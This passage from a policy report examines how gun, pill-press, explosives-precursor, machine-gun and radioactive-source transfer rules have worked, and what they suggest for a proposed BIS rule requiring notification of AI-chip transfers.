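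Kleck's estimates of compliance in the same two states were far lower, at about a tenth of private transfers or less. Some sellers may promise a check in writing and then skip it when they meet the buyer. The two results also cover different transfers. People who advertise on Armslist deal with strangers, any of whom could be the police, while Kleck's figures include transfers between friends and relatives who never advertise. If that is the main reason for the gap, sellers obey these laws mostly when they advertise publicly. A chip broker with a few regular customers would then be less likely to report sales than a company that advertises its old servers to the public.

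### What a count of advertisements can show

Everytown also collected over 9 million Armslist posts from 2018 to 2020 and removed exact duplicates. Unlicensed sellers posted an average of 1.6 million gun advertisements a year, compared with 393,000 from licensed dealers. About 1.2 million of the unlicensed sellers' ads each year came from states that did not require a background check for the sale. This is good evidence that a large supply of guns is available to anyone who wants to avoid a background check.

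In August 2026, Everytown still cited this collection of ads in its comment to ATF and said that 78 percent came from unlicensed sellers. The original report put that share at 80 percent, and used 78 percent for the share of private ads that came from states without a background check requirement. An earlier New York Times count, quoted in Brookings' *Felons Buying Guns Online*, found about 170,000 guns for sale on Armslist in three months, and private sellers posted 94 percent of the ads. These shares depend on how sellers label themselves, so an unlicensed dealer who poses as a private owner is counted as a private seller.

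An advertisement also may not lead to a sale. The seller may keep the gun, sell it elsewhere, or post it again at a lower price, so that the new ad is not an exact duplicate of the old one. GAO describes an FBI agent who was dealing without a license. From 2005 to 2008, he posted at least 280 gun listings on one website, including repeat listings for guns that had not reached his target price. Investigators established that he sold at least 51 guns. Counting each ad as a sale would give more than five times that number.

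Repeat listings can still help to identify such a dealer. UC Davis' *Who is 'engaged in the business' of selling firearms?* points out that police typically discover a missing background check only if the gun turns up in a crime, whereas several listings by one seller are visible as soon as they appear. But it is hard to link the ads to one seller. *Mayors Against Illegal Guns Releases New Investigation*, a release from the group that became Everytown, notes that a gun show reveals how much a seller has on the table but the internet does not. It also says that high-volume private sellers were "transferring" tens of thousands of guns online, though ads alone cannot establish that the guns were transferred.

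Online gun ads are poor evidence of whether a background check took place. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Few online firearm listings require or conduct background checks* (2019) describes a study of Armslist listings from 2008 to 2018. The Minnesota Daily reported that 9 percent of the 4.9 million listings showed evidence of a check. But some sellers may always go through a dealer without saying so in the ad, and others may mention a check but not insist on it.

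Comparisons between states have a different problem. *What a Difference a Law Makes*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, found nearly twice as many online gun ads per person in states that did not require checks on private sales, and attributed the difference to the laws. New York City found that states with more Craigslist gun ads per person also supplied more crime guns to other states. Both patterns could arise simply because people in some states own more guns and so have more to sell.

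In 2018 Everytown also posted fake gun ads in Florida, Georgia, Ohio and Tennessee and looked up the public records of more than 430 people who replied. Nearly one in nine could not legally have a gun, whereas only 1.5 percent of official background checks end in a denial. A higher share is to be expected among online buyers, because barred people have good reason to avoid sales with a check. However, the people who replied to the ads would not necessarily have bought a gun. Moms Demand Action's *New Everytown Investigation Finds in 2018 Nearly 1.2 Million Ads on Armslist.com* (2019) announced the results the day before a House hearing on background checks.

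A similar exercise in Vermont found a lower share, with seven of the 169 people who replied barred from having guns, the Los Angeles Times reported. From this, the gun-control group behind the study estimated that felons and domestic abusers had obtained 126 guns through three websites that year. With only seven cases, the true share could be between about 2 and 8 percent. If the group reached its estimate by multiplying the share by a number of sales, that range would give between 60 and 250 guns.

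Ad counts would be more useful for tracking change over time, such as whether private sellers left the market after ATF's 2024 rule. Charles Lanfear, a criminologist at Cambridge, tried this with a program that had collected Armslist ads every few days since 2021. The data had such large gaps that he had to start again, requesting posts one identification number at a time. Lanfear's *Did closing the gun show loophole actually work?* also compares licenses and background checks in 25 states where the rule should have mattered with those in 21 states and the District of Columbia, which already required checks on private sales. Background checks barely changed. New licenses rose by about 11 percent relative to the comparison group, but the interval runs from a 1 percent fall to a 24 percent rise. Without the ad data, Lanfear could not tell whether sellers had ignored the rule or whether it had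 covered few of them. Judging a chip notification rule from online listings would require a reliable collection of listings from before the rule begins.

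## Online marketplaces: legal duties, liability and house rules

Unlicensed sellers post more than a million gun advertisements a year on Armslist alone. No agency could inspect all of those sellers, but the company that runs the site could impose new rules on all of them. A marketplace can therefore control sellers whom the government cannot reach individually, if it has a reason to and the sellers can't easily go elsewhere.

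American websites have taken three approaches to private gun sales. Facebook, eBay and Craigslist ban them. GunBroker, an auction site, allows them but requires a licensed dealer to handle each transfer. Armslist leaves buyers and sellers responsible for following the law. These are mostly house rules, which the companies adopted voluntarily and could drop.

### Facebook's ban

Facebook was once a major gun market, where people arranged sales in groups for enthusiasts. It banned private gun sales in January 2016, under pressure from activists and government agencies. Licensed retailers could still promote their businesses there but could not take orders, according to MPR News' *Facebook announces stricter policy on firearms sales* (2016).

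A Facebook executive told Fortune (2016) that the company planned to rely solely on user reports to enforce the ban. That method is weak in gun-trading groups, where few members have a reason to report a sale. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s ban on gun sales gives sellers 10 strikes before booting them* (2022), a Washington Post report based on internal documents, reported that users could break the rule ten times before losing their accounts. The limit was higher until 2020. One insider said, "The only ramification was that a seller's post was taken down." TikTok banned users after one offer to sell a gun.

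Facebook issues strikes only for the posts it catches. If it caught one in five of a seller's posts, the tenth strike would come after 50 posts on average, and if it caught one in twenty, after 200. Facebook replied that nearly 90 percent of people with a strike for guns had only one, because most had broken the rule by accident and stopped when told. Some surely did break it by accident, since the sales themselves are usually legal. But a seller who disguised later posts after the first strike would look the same in Facebook's figures.

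Sellers disguised their posts. Facebook allows advertisements for gun cases, and a Post reporter who answered several of them received three private messages offering a gun. The Wall Street Journal found that other sellers pretended to offer stickers with gun makers' logos, according to a summary in GigaLaw's *Gun Sellers Find New Tactic to Avoid Facebook's Limits on Selling Guns*. *We searched for listings of gun parts on Facebook*, by the watchdog group Media Matters, also reports coded listings for complete guns.

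Nobody seems to have measured whether Facebook's ban reduced gun sales or moved them elsewhere. It probably reduced sales on Facebook, because a buyer has to know the code to find a gun. But anyone who left could use Armslist, and Everytown's count of Armslist ads begins two years after the ban, so it can't show whether they rose when the ban took effect. Bans may also mainly drive out sellers who follow rules. That would fit New York City's undercover test, in which the few sellers who used Craigslist despite its ban were the most willing to sell.

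### Sending every sale through a dealer

GunBroker's *Legal Issues Buying and Selling Firearms* tells buyers to find a nearby licensed dealer for the transfer before they bid. K-BID, another auction site, applies the same rule to estates that believe they are exempt and to local buyers who collect a gun in person. The buyer typically pays the dealer a fee of $30 to $50.

GunBroker's house rule requires sales to go through a dealer, much as a universal background check law would. Its auctions attract bidders from across the country, and most interstate sales need a dealer anyway, so the rule adds a step only when the buyer and seller live in the same state. Armslist's users often arrange to meet locally, so the same rule would change many more of their sales.

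Compulsory routing has not stopped GunBroker from attracting business. Outdoor Holding Company (2026), its owner, calls it the largest online marketplace for firearms and related products, and reported revenue of $13.9 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 10 percent from a year earlier. But people who want to avoid a check can use another site, so GunBroker's rule may make its own sales safer without much reducing unchecked sales nationwide.

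The rule also depends on dealers being willing to process private sales. ATF tells them that doing so is "purely voluntary under federal law", and some dealers in Colorado refused even after the state required the checks. GunBroker never holds the gun, so a buyer and seller who meet through the site could still complete the sale without a dealer, at the risk of suspension.

Payment companies also have some control over these marketplaces. GunBroker forbids its users to pay for guns through PayPal, Venmo, Zelle and similar services because those services' terms do not allow it. A few payment companies can therefore restrict sales on many sites at once, although buyers and sellers who meet in person can still use cash.

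### Section 230 and the Armslist cases

People whose relatives were killed with guns advertised on Armslist have sued the company, arguing that it designed the site to help buyers avoid background checks. Their main obstacle has been Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat a website "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

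Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York court ruling that an online service could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory posts because it had deleted other offensive posts. Under that ruling, a site that moderated nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed this incentive not to moderate by protecting sites either way.

The leading gun case is *Yasmeen Daniel v. Armslist, LLC* (2019), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the facts as the plaintiff alleged them. In October 2012, a judge issued a restraining order against Radcliffe Haughton, who had assaulted his wife, Zina, and threatened to kill her. The order barred him from having a gun for four years. He advertised on Armslist for a handgun "asap", found one listed by a private seller, and paid $500 for it in a McDonald's parking lot. The next day he killed Zina and two other people at the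 spa where she worked, and then killed himself.

Zina's daughter sued Armslist. She pointed out that buyers could filter the ads to see only private sellers, who do not have to run checks in Wisconsin. Users did not need an account, and they could flag an ad as "overpriced" but not as illegal. She argued that Armslist should have collected buyers' names and addresses and withheld sellers' contact details until it confirmed a buyer could lawfully own a gun.

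Section 230 protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of content someone else provided. A site loses this protection if it helped develop the unlawful content, which courts take to mean that it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The housing site Roommates.com lost its immunity because it required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then filtered listings by the answers, and housing law forbids such discrimination. A dating site could do the same and keep its immunity, because it is legal to choose a partner on those grounds.

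The Wisconsin court decided that Armslist's filter was more like the dating site's. Private sales without a check are legal in Wisconsin, so the filter had lawful uses and was therefore a "neutral tool". Whether Armslist knew or even intended that barred buyers would use it did not matter, because Section 230 does not require good faith. The law allowed the missing safeguards but did not require them. The exemption for private sellers thus protected both the man who sold Haughton the gun, who had no duty to run a check, and the website, which could lawfully help buyers find sellers like him.

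A lower appeals court had ruled the other way in 2018, reasoning that the design of a website is its operator's own conduct. The Supreme Court replied, borrowing from the Roommates.com case, that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawsuits claiming that they had encouraged a user's crime. That concern is reasonable for a company that would have to judge millions of posts, but less persuasive for a search filter, which Armslist designed once and could remove without reading any ads.

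### Later federal rulings

Four years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reached the same result for different reasons in *Erin Bauer v. Armslist, LLC* (2023), which combined two cases. In one, a man whom a court had barred from having guns bought a handgun from a private seller through Armslist and killed his wife and himself the next day. In the other, a buyer got a pistol through the site and resold it, and the pistol later reached a man who shot a Chicago police commander.

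The judges read Section 230 more narrowly than the Wisconsin court. They wrote that it was not a comprehensive immunity and might not cover a claim that a site's own content was at fault. They compared the allegations with the case against Grokster, a company sued over software designed to help people copy music illegally. But they did not have to decide whether Section 230 applied, because the claims failed under Wisconsin law. The legislature had required dealers to check buyers and keep records, but not private sellers or websites, and the judges refused to impose that duty on them through a negligence suit.

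The police commander's widow also argued that Armslist should have monitored high-volume sellers. This claim failed because she had not alleged that the first buyer was barred from having a gun, only that he "may have feared" failing a check. The resale made it harder to connect the website with the shooting. Anyone suing a marketplace over a chip would face the same difficulty if the chip had passed through two or three resellers after the online sale.

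Goldman (2023), a law professor, reports in *Armslist Defeats Lawsuits Over Illegal Gun Sales (Without Section 230’s Help)* that the full court declined to rehear the case. Goldman adds that defendants often win such cases without Section 230, but that the cases take longer and cost more because the court has to examine the facts. So even if Congress repealed Section 230 for gun sales, plaintiffs in a state like Wisconsin would still have to identify a legal duty that the website had breached.

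A more recent ruling shows where the immunity may end. EZ Lynk sold a device that could defeat a vehicle's emission controls when used with other companies' software. A trial court dismissed the government's civil suit under Section 230. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in New York revived it, because the government had adequately alleged that the defendants "directly and materially contributed to" the unlawful software, according to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025). The appeals court decided only that the case could proceed, and EZ Lynk made hardware as well as running a platform, so the ruling may not help much against a site that only hosts ads.

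### Pill presses: a duty on every sale

Federal law treats pill presses very differently from guns. Criminals use the presses to make counterfeit medicines, some laced with fentanyl. Gilbert (2024) explains in *Stop the Presses! DEA and DOJ Fine eBay for not Reporting Sales* that nobody needs to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to sell a press, but anyone who sells one is a "regulated person". The seller must verify the buyer's identity, keep a record, tell DEA when the buyer places the order, and file a form within 15 days of shipping. Because these duties depend on the machine and not on the seller's occupation, the law avoids the long dispute in gun law over who is "engaged in the business". On Gilbert's account, someone who sells a single used press has the same duties as a manufacturer.

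In January 2024, eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle claims that it had ignored these duties since October 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that eBay's users sold thousands of high-capacity presses to American buyers and that the vast majority went to residential addresses. Hundreds of buyers also got counterfeit dies, such as ones that stamp pills with the "M30" mark of a real oxycodone tablet. The department later prosecuted many buyers for drug trafficking. eBay had not verified buyers' identities or reported any of the sales to DEA.

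eBay neither owned the presses nor shipped them, so why would it have to report their sale? The agreement stresses that eBay helps users to complete purchases and takes a percentage of the price. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales* (2024) adds that this was apparently the first time the department had applied the statute's "broker" role to an online marketplace in pill press sales. A broker can arrange a sale without ever owning the goods, so the government did not need to prove that eBay was the seller.

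No court has tested this theory. The settlement records that eBay "specifically denies" being subject to these parts of the law, and DEA's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* (2024) describes the claims as "allegations only". eBay (2024) said it had acted lawfully and settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit. It also said it had begun removing presses and dies years before the government showed any interest, keeping tens of thousands of listings off the site. Both accounts could be true, since eBay could have blocked tens of thousands of listings and still missed thousands.

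Another case suggests that eBay might have won in court. The Environmental Protection Agency sued it over more than 300,000 listings for devices that defeat emission controls, as well as pesticides and a paint remover, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024. Goldman's *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws* reports that the judge held that a seller must possess either the item or its title, and eBay had neither. Section 230 also protected eBay, because its automatic messages and payment software did not contribute to what made the products illegal. The government dropped its appeal in April 2025, so the dismissal stands (Sidley, *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay*, 2025).

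The broker theory would avoid the judge's first objection but perhaps not the second. Goldman notes that Section 230 would not have applied if the government had brought criminal charges. Liability can also depend on whether the marketplace physically holds the goods. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was a "distributor" of hazardous goods that it stored and shipped for other merchants, though Goldman doubts whether courts would uphold this more broadly. A marketplace that stored and shipped used servers for their owners would be more exposed to liability than one that only listed them.

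### Reporting turned into a ban

The law on pill presses was meant to let lawful sales continue and make each machine traceable, but the large marketplaces stopped the sales. DEA announced in August 2020 that Amazon had agreed to ban the machines, and the settlement requires eBay to continue its ban. Partnership for Safe Medicines expected other sites to do the same "rather than undertake the burden of compliance", which would leave the trade to overseas platforms that US regulators can hardly reach. The group had monitored this market for years and considered eBay's removals a success, but it gave no figures for sales before and after, or for sales abroad, so the evidence for displacement, as with guns, is mostly informed prediction.

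Every quarter, eBay must report to the government the sellers and buyers in any sale completed despite the ban, along with the sellers it has suspended. The reports therefore cover only the rule-breakers eBay catches. This duty lasts three years and ends in January 2027. If eBay sells its marketplace before then, the new owner must take over the obligations, and a sale contract that omits them is void. Without such a clause, a company could escape its reporting duties through a takeover.

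A chip notification rule could have the same side effect. If a marketplace had to verify the buyer of every used accelerator and could face a large penalty for each mistake, it might well decide that the fees were not worth the risk and stop listing them. BIS would then receive no reports from that site, and resellers, including honest ones, would move to brokers or foreign sites.

### The EU's rules on explosives precursors

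The European Union has put duties directly on online marketplaces in its rules on explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can turn into homemade bombs. Terrorists used such bombs in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, among other attacks that EU Monitor lists. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) names marketplaces separately from the "economic operators" who supply the chemicals. An operator can be any person or company, so small sellers cannot escape the definition by arguing that they are not really businesses.

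EU marketplaces must watch for suspicious transactions and report them, including attempted ones, to a national contact point within 24 hours of considering them suspicious. They may refuse the transaction, according to the European Parliament's summary, but must report it either way. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) are addressed to marketplaces as well as to suppliers and national authorities. An American site accused of ignoring gun or pesticide sales can argue that it isn't the seller, but that argument does little for an EU marketplace because the law covers marketplaces too.

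The EU rule also requires less than the American one on pill presses, since a site has to report only suspicious sales. That avoids burdening ordinary trade and gives companies less reason to ban the goods. But a careful smuggler who orders accelerators through a front company with a plausible website might never trigger a report. A duty to report every sale would at least create a record of the front company's name and the serial numbers.

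The regulation provides for a monitoring programme and an evaluation, but no evaluation of its results appears to be public. A count of reports would not show whether the regulation works. Many reports could mean that marketplaces are vigilant or that they report harmless customers to protect themselves, and few could mean that terrorists have stayed away or gone unnoticed.

### When a marketplace can control sales

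A ban or a reporting duty works best when sellers have few other platforms to turn to. Gun sellers who dislike GunBroker's rule can use Armslist instead, and one permissive site is enough to undermine a rule if buyers know about it. Even a rule that bound every American site would miss foreign sites and private deals. This seriously limits what such rules can do for chips, because a broker with 2,000 accelerators and a list of customers doesn't need to advertise.

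The platform also has to recognize the goods. Facebook's software could not easily tell a listing for an empty gun case from one that was really offering a pistol. Listings for data-center GPUs are easier to search for because sellers normally have to name the model, since buyers will not pay thousands of dollars for an unspecified card. A seller could still advertise something harmless and name the real product in a private message. A marketplace could make this harder by requiring a serial number for each chip, which BIS could compare with the manufacturer's records.

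A platform may recognize an advertisement but never learn whether the item sold. eBay processes payments and takes a share of the price, so it can link an item to its buyer and seller. Armslist knows only that someone posted an ad, and often doesn't know who. The INFORM Act counts only sales paid for through the marketplace, and a chip rule that did the same would give sellers a reason to take payment elsewhere.

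Finally, the company needs a legal reason to act, since house rules last only as long as its managers support them. Before Facebook's 2016 ban, its executives were divided over whether to forbid private gun sales, which were legal and popular. Section 230 weakens the threat of lawsuits, but it probably would not block a federal duty to report completed sales. In the Armslist case, the Seventh Circuit cited its earlier decision to let Chicago pursue the ticket site StubHub for taxes on its users' sales, because the city was not treating StubHub as a publisher. A duty to report who bought an accelerator is more like that tax than like liability for a bad ad.

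Such a duty would still have to be less burdensome for marketplaces than a ban. One provision of the pill-press settlement might help. The government promised not to bring civil claims over what eBay reports, so long as the company acts with reasonable care. eBay got that protection only after it had banned the machines. A marketplace that had it from the start would risk less by keeping accelerators on its site and reporting who bought them.

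## Regimes in which every owner is registered or licensed

A duty on marketplaces misses private deals, but two US regimes cover every holder. A person who wants a machine gun needs ATF's approval for that particular gun, and a business that wants a large radioactive source needs a license. Neither regime exempts occasional sellers. If private transfers were always the weak point of transfer controls, we would expect them to evade these regimes too.

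### How a private owner sells a machine gun

Suppose a collector agrees to sell a friend a machine gun registered under the National Firearms Act (NFA), which also covers silencers and a few other weapons. According to ATF's *Machineguns, Destructive Devices and Certain Other Firearms* (2016), the collector files Form 4, which gives the gun's type and serial number and both people's names and addresses. The friend supplies a photograph and two sets of fingerprints. The transfer carries a $200 tax, which Congress cut to zero in 2025 for silencers and some other items but kept for machine guns. ATF runs a background check, and the collector must keep the gun until ATF approves the application and registers it to the friend.

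Heirs need approval too. An executor may hold a dead owner's machine guns during probate, but ATF checks each heir before the executor transfers the guns.

It is a crime to possess a National Firearms Act (NFA) weapon that is registered to someone else or to nobody, and an owner can't register one late. Congress offered a 30-day amnesty in 1968, and any weapon still unregistered when it ended is contraband, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007). A buyer therefore has a strong reason to insist on the transfer form, because without it the buyer can't legally keep or resell the gun. The seller has a reason too, because without the form the registry would still list the seller as the owner if police found the gun. The buyer of an ordinary pistol, by contrast, gains little from a record of the sale.

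Approval before delivery can be slow. The average wait for Form 4 fell from 81 days in 2004 to nine in 2006, after ATF hired more data clerks. By 2016, applications took about four months, and ATF expected new checks to lengthen that to six to eight months at first. ATF's *Current Processing Times* (2026) gives an average of five days in October 2026 for electronic applications to make and register a weapon. A wait of several months is tolerable for a collector but could ruin the sale of used servers that are losing value.

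### Machine guns in crime

ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* reports 782,958 registered machine guns as of May 2024, among about 8.7 million items registered under the National Firearms Act. ATF's *National Firearms Act Registered Weapons by State* (2018) reports 638,260 in February 2018. Congress closed the private market to new machine guns in 1986, but the number has grown because the registry also covers police departments, manufacturers and dealers. The total is therefore not a count of the machine guns private owners can trade.

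Criminals seem to rarely use registered machine guns. ATF reviewed records from 2006 to 2014 and found twelve cases in which owners of NFA weapons were convicted of crimes, but no evidence that they had used those weapons in those crimes. ATF was arguing for stricter rules at the time, so it had reason to report such use. GunCite, a gun-rights site, cites older testimony from an ATF director who knew of fewer than ten crimes involving legally owned machine guns.

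*Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from seventeen state attorneys general, offers weaker evidence. The letter opposes an ATF proposal to let military contractors register and sell surplus NFA weapons, and it notes that ATF's main tables of traced crime guns have no category for machine guns or silencers. But ATF may have left them out for reasons other than rarity, and the same letter mentions 169 machine guns among the guns traced from Massachusetts and Illinois in 2023.

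Many of those 169 may have been conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. Federal law treats the part itself as a machine gun. Police recovered and ATF traced 658 suspected devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023. People who make or smuggle in these parts never register them, so a rule about transfers between registered owners does not stop them.

Some machine guns are also diverted from institutions. Licensed gun businesses reported the theft of 59 machine guns from 2017 to 2021. ATF traced 208 machine guns recovered in crimes between 2019 and 2023 to law enforcement agencies.

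There is little direct evidence about unreported private sales. ATF traced 5,916 NFA weapons from 2006 to 2013 and mentioned at least seven cases in which the person who had a traced weapon was not its registered owner. These figures don't give a rate of unreported sales, because seven is only a minimum and some of the seven weapons may have been stolen or borrowed.

### Errors in the registry

A registry can also be wrong when owners obey the law. In 2007, the Inspector General investigated complaints that mistakes in ATF's registry could send innocent owners to prison. The Inspector General's office surveyed 299 ATF inspectors, who compare the registry with licensed dealers' stock. Of these, 46.5 percent found a discrepancy "always" or "most of the time", and 44.4 percent said the registry was at fault that often. Only 2 percent said the dealer was usually at fault.

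An inspector who checks 100 weapons against their records will find at least one discrepancy 63 percent of the time even if only 1 percent of the records contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so these figures don't mean that nearly half the records were wrong. The survey also covered dealers' stock, so it is weak evidence of how accurate private owners' records are.

Even so, some of the faults were serious. The database could create two records for one weapon or list the wrong owner. If a form covered several weapons, changing one weapon's record could alter the records of all the others. ATF staff had no common manual for entering data, and 61 reports of discrepancies were waiting for correction.

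The Inspector General found no case in which a registry error had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution. Dealers resolved most discrepancies by producing the approved form, which owners must keep as proof of registration. ATF had to do further research on about a quarter. A chip registry would need a similar second record, such as a receipt for each filed report. Otherwise, a company could be penalized for a clerk's typing error.

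### Gun trusts

The registered owner of an NFA weapon can be a company or a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees manage property for others. Until 2016, only individual applicants had to submit fingerprints, photographs and a local police chief's signature. Applications from trusts and companies rose from 1,938 in 2004 to 90,726 in 2014.

In 2009, a trade group for NFA dealers and collectors asked ATF to close this gap because people barred from having guns could use a trust to avoid the check. ATF described one application that it refused only because staff recognized the trust's name and the weapon from a barred person's earlier application, so it might have approved the application if the trust had used a different name.

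Most people probably set up trusts for other reasons. Trusts make inheritance easier and let several people use a weapon lawfully, and some police chiefs refused to sign anyone's application. ATF admitted that it could not tell why trusts had become so popular. A dealer also had to check whoever collected the weapon, but that person could be a trustee with a clean record while another trustee was barred from having guns.

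ATF's refusals of individual applicants give one estimate of how many barred people were approved through trusts and companies. From 2010 to 2014, ATF refused about 270 of 115,842 individual applications because of background checks, or 0.23 percent. At that rate, checks would have stopped about 510 of the 217,996 applications from trusts and companies. ATF pointed to the FBI's denial rate for gun buyers generally, 1.24 percent, which would give about 2,700. The lower rate is the better starting point because it comes from people applying for the same weapons, but it may be too low because individuals knew that ATF would check them, which gave barred people a reason to apply through a trust.

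The 2016 rule required fingerprints, photographs and background checks for every "responsible person", meaning anyone with the power to direct what the trust or company does with its guns. It also replaced the police chief's signature with a notice to the chief.

ATF considered requiring trusts to report each new responsible person within 30 days. It dropped the idea after opponents replied that companies change managers too often for this to work, and that the law let ATF identify buyers only when a weapon changed hands. A trust could therefore pass its checks and add a trustee a month later without telling ATF, as long as it acquired no more weapons and remained the same legal entity. It would still be a crime for a barred trustee to possess the gun, but the registry would not show that the trustee had been added. Chips owned by a company raise the same problem when new people take over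 the company.

### Tracking radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to sterilize equipment and inspect welds. A terrorist could put the same material in a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or one of the 39 states it has given this authority, licenses everyone who holds the more dangerous sources.

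Regulators sort the material into five categories by how much of it there is relative to the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone:

| Category | Multiple of the smallest injurious amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 and 5 | Unlikely to cause permanent injury |

The National Source Tracking System has followed category 1 and 2 radioactive sources since January 2009. NRC says licensees first reported the sources they already had. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) explains that they must now report each source's manufacture, shipment, arrival, disassembly and disposal by the end of the next business day, giving its serial number and site address. Because the sender reports a shipment and the recipient reports its arrival, one missing report leaves a mismatch that NRC can investigate.

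The regime for radioactive sources is closer to a chip notification rule than the machine gun regime is, because the government learns of a transfer afterwards and does not approve each one. Before a transfer, the seller checks the buyer's license. Sellers of category 1 and 2 sources must verify it with the regulator or through an NRC database. According to GAO in 2022, sellers of category 3 sources could accept a copy of the license instead, and the tracking system did not cover those sources.

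### GAO's shell companies

GAO has repeatedly tested these controls with fictitious companies. In 2007, one of them got a genuine NRC license, which GAO's investigators altered. They then got suppliers to agree to sell them a dangerous quantity of material. For its 2016 report *Nuclear Security*, GAO set up three such companies. Regulators stopped two, but the third got a license and secured commitments for a category 2 quantity by combining several category 3 orders.

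In the 2022 test, investigators used forged licenses to buy category 3 material from two US vendors. They refused delivery, so the material stayed with the shipper. A foreign vendor that received a third order contacted the state regulator about the license, although US rules did not require it to, and the regulator alerted the FBI. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts this order as a failed attempt because someone spotted the forgery. One phone call exposed it, but this depended on a vendor willing to risk losing a sale.

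Like a sales threshold, the category boundary gives buyers an incentive to split orders. Two orders, each for six times the injurious amount, fall in category 3, but together they make twelve times that amount, which is category 2. In 2009, NRC staff recommended tracking category 3 sources, but the commissioners split two to two and the proposal failed.

NRC and GAO disagree partly about which harms to count. NRC told GAO that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material would not do enough damage to justify an immediate order, and it considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. GAO also counts economic damage and deaths during an evacuation. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where less than a category 3 quantity of cesium led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. NRC did agree to write a rule on verifying category 3 licenses, which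 it expected to finish no earlier than the end of 2023.

All these tests involved false buyers, so none tested whether a genuine licensee would sell a source without reporting it. Insiders are also known to steal sources. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, planned to release the material at a mall.

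### What the two regimes have in common

| | Ordinary pistol, private sale under federal law | Machine gun | Category 1 or 2 source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before delivery | None | ATF approves the transfer | Seller verifies the buyer's license |
| Record of the new holder | None | Central registry | Reports from both sides |
| Holding it without registration or a license | Legal for most people | Crime | Illegal |
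| Known leaks | Unrecorded resales | Conversion devices, theft, police stock, changes within trusts | False licenses, orders split into smaller ones, insider theft |

Registered machine guns and large radioactive sources also have serial numbers, and both are expensive and much rarer than pistols. The rules for each make the new holder responsible for having the right papers. State private-sale laws mostly do not, so the buyer of a pistol can usually keep it lawfully even if the seller skipped the check.

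Private transfers are not always the main way people get goods illegally. When the law covers every holder, they seem more likely to steal the goods, make them or acquire a false identity. This conclusion is firmer for machine guns than for radioactive sources, which private individuals don't normally trade.

### Whether a larger market would comply

Collectors might obey the machine gun rules even if the rules were weaker, because they own something valuable that they could lose and most have already passed a background check. High prices may also put off criminals regardless of the law. Opponents of the 2016 rule argued that crimes with registered weapons were too rare to justify more regulation, while ATF answered that the rarity might show that the existing rules worked. The record fits both ATF's explanation and the one based on owners and prices.

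The spread of conversion devices shows that criminals want automatic weapons, but they seldom get them from registered owners. That could be because the registry makes those owners careful, or because an illegal conversion device is much cheaper than a collector's machine gun.

Silencers provide a partial test because they are far more common, with 3.5 million in the registry in May 2024, more than four times the number of machine guns. ATF processed 57,294 NFA items on Form 4 in 2013 and 471,239 in 2023. The system can therefore handle a large market, but the count includes dealers' sales to customers, and nobody has measured how many private owners skip the form. Silencers are also less useful than pistols to most robbers, so rare use of silencers in crime would not prove that the registry works.

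Holders of radioactive sources are also different, because a hospital or an inspection company needs its license to stay in business and a regulator can take it away. A cloud company with thousands of accelerators might be similarly careful about following the rules, but a broker who registers a company for one deal has much less to lose.

Like these goods, AI accelerators have serial numbers and high prices. Nobody can make an advanced one in a workshop, so smugglers would lack the kind of substitute that criminals now use for registered machine guns. They would have more reason to get real chips through front companies, as GAO did with radioactive material. A ban on possessing unregistered chips would make buyers in the United States insist on the paperwork, but it would do little to deter a buyer in China, where US authorities can't seize the hardware.

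## Chip notification proposals tested on small sellers and brokers

The notification rule that Grunewald and Fist drafted in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would require much less of owners than the regimes for machine guns and radioactive sources. Owners would not need a license to hold chips, and a sale would need BIS's approval only where export law already requires it. They would have to tell BIS about certain transfers afterwards, but small ones would be exempt. The draft does not specify what counts as one item, so it is unclear how many chips a seller could transfer under that exemption.

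### The draft, clause by clause

The draft would add a section to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The section would go in a part that already contains special reporting requirements, such as one that makes exporters of certain high-performance computers file reports after shipping them to some countries. Grunewald and Fist adapted the wording from a similar requirement for thermal imaging cameras, and they think BIS could adopt the section without new legal powers or a larger budget.

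The main clauses are:

- Reports are due when more than 100 items change owner or location over any three months and a foreign place or entity is involved. The items must fall under ECCN 4A090, the export classification code for computers and assemblies that contain advanced chips.
- The owner before the transfer must make sure that BIS gets the report.
- The report is a spreadsheet with each item's serial number, product name and code, and whether the owner has declared it lost. It also gives the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever owns or runs the new site. The sender attaches the purchase order if there is one.
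- The deadline is the end of the month after the transfer, so a seller who transfers servers on March 10 has until April 30.

A change of ownership includes gifts and transfers between affiliated companies, but not leases. A change of location includes any move to another address, even between two buildings of the same company.

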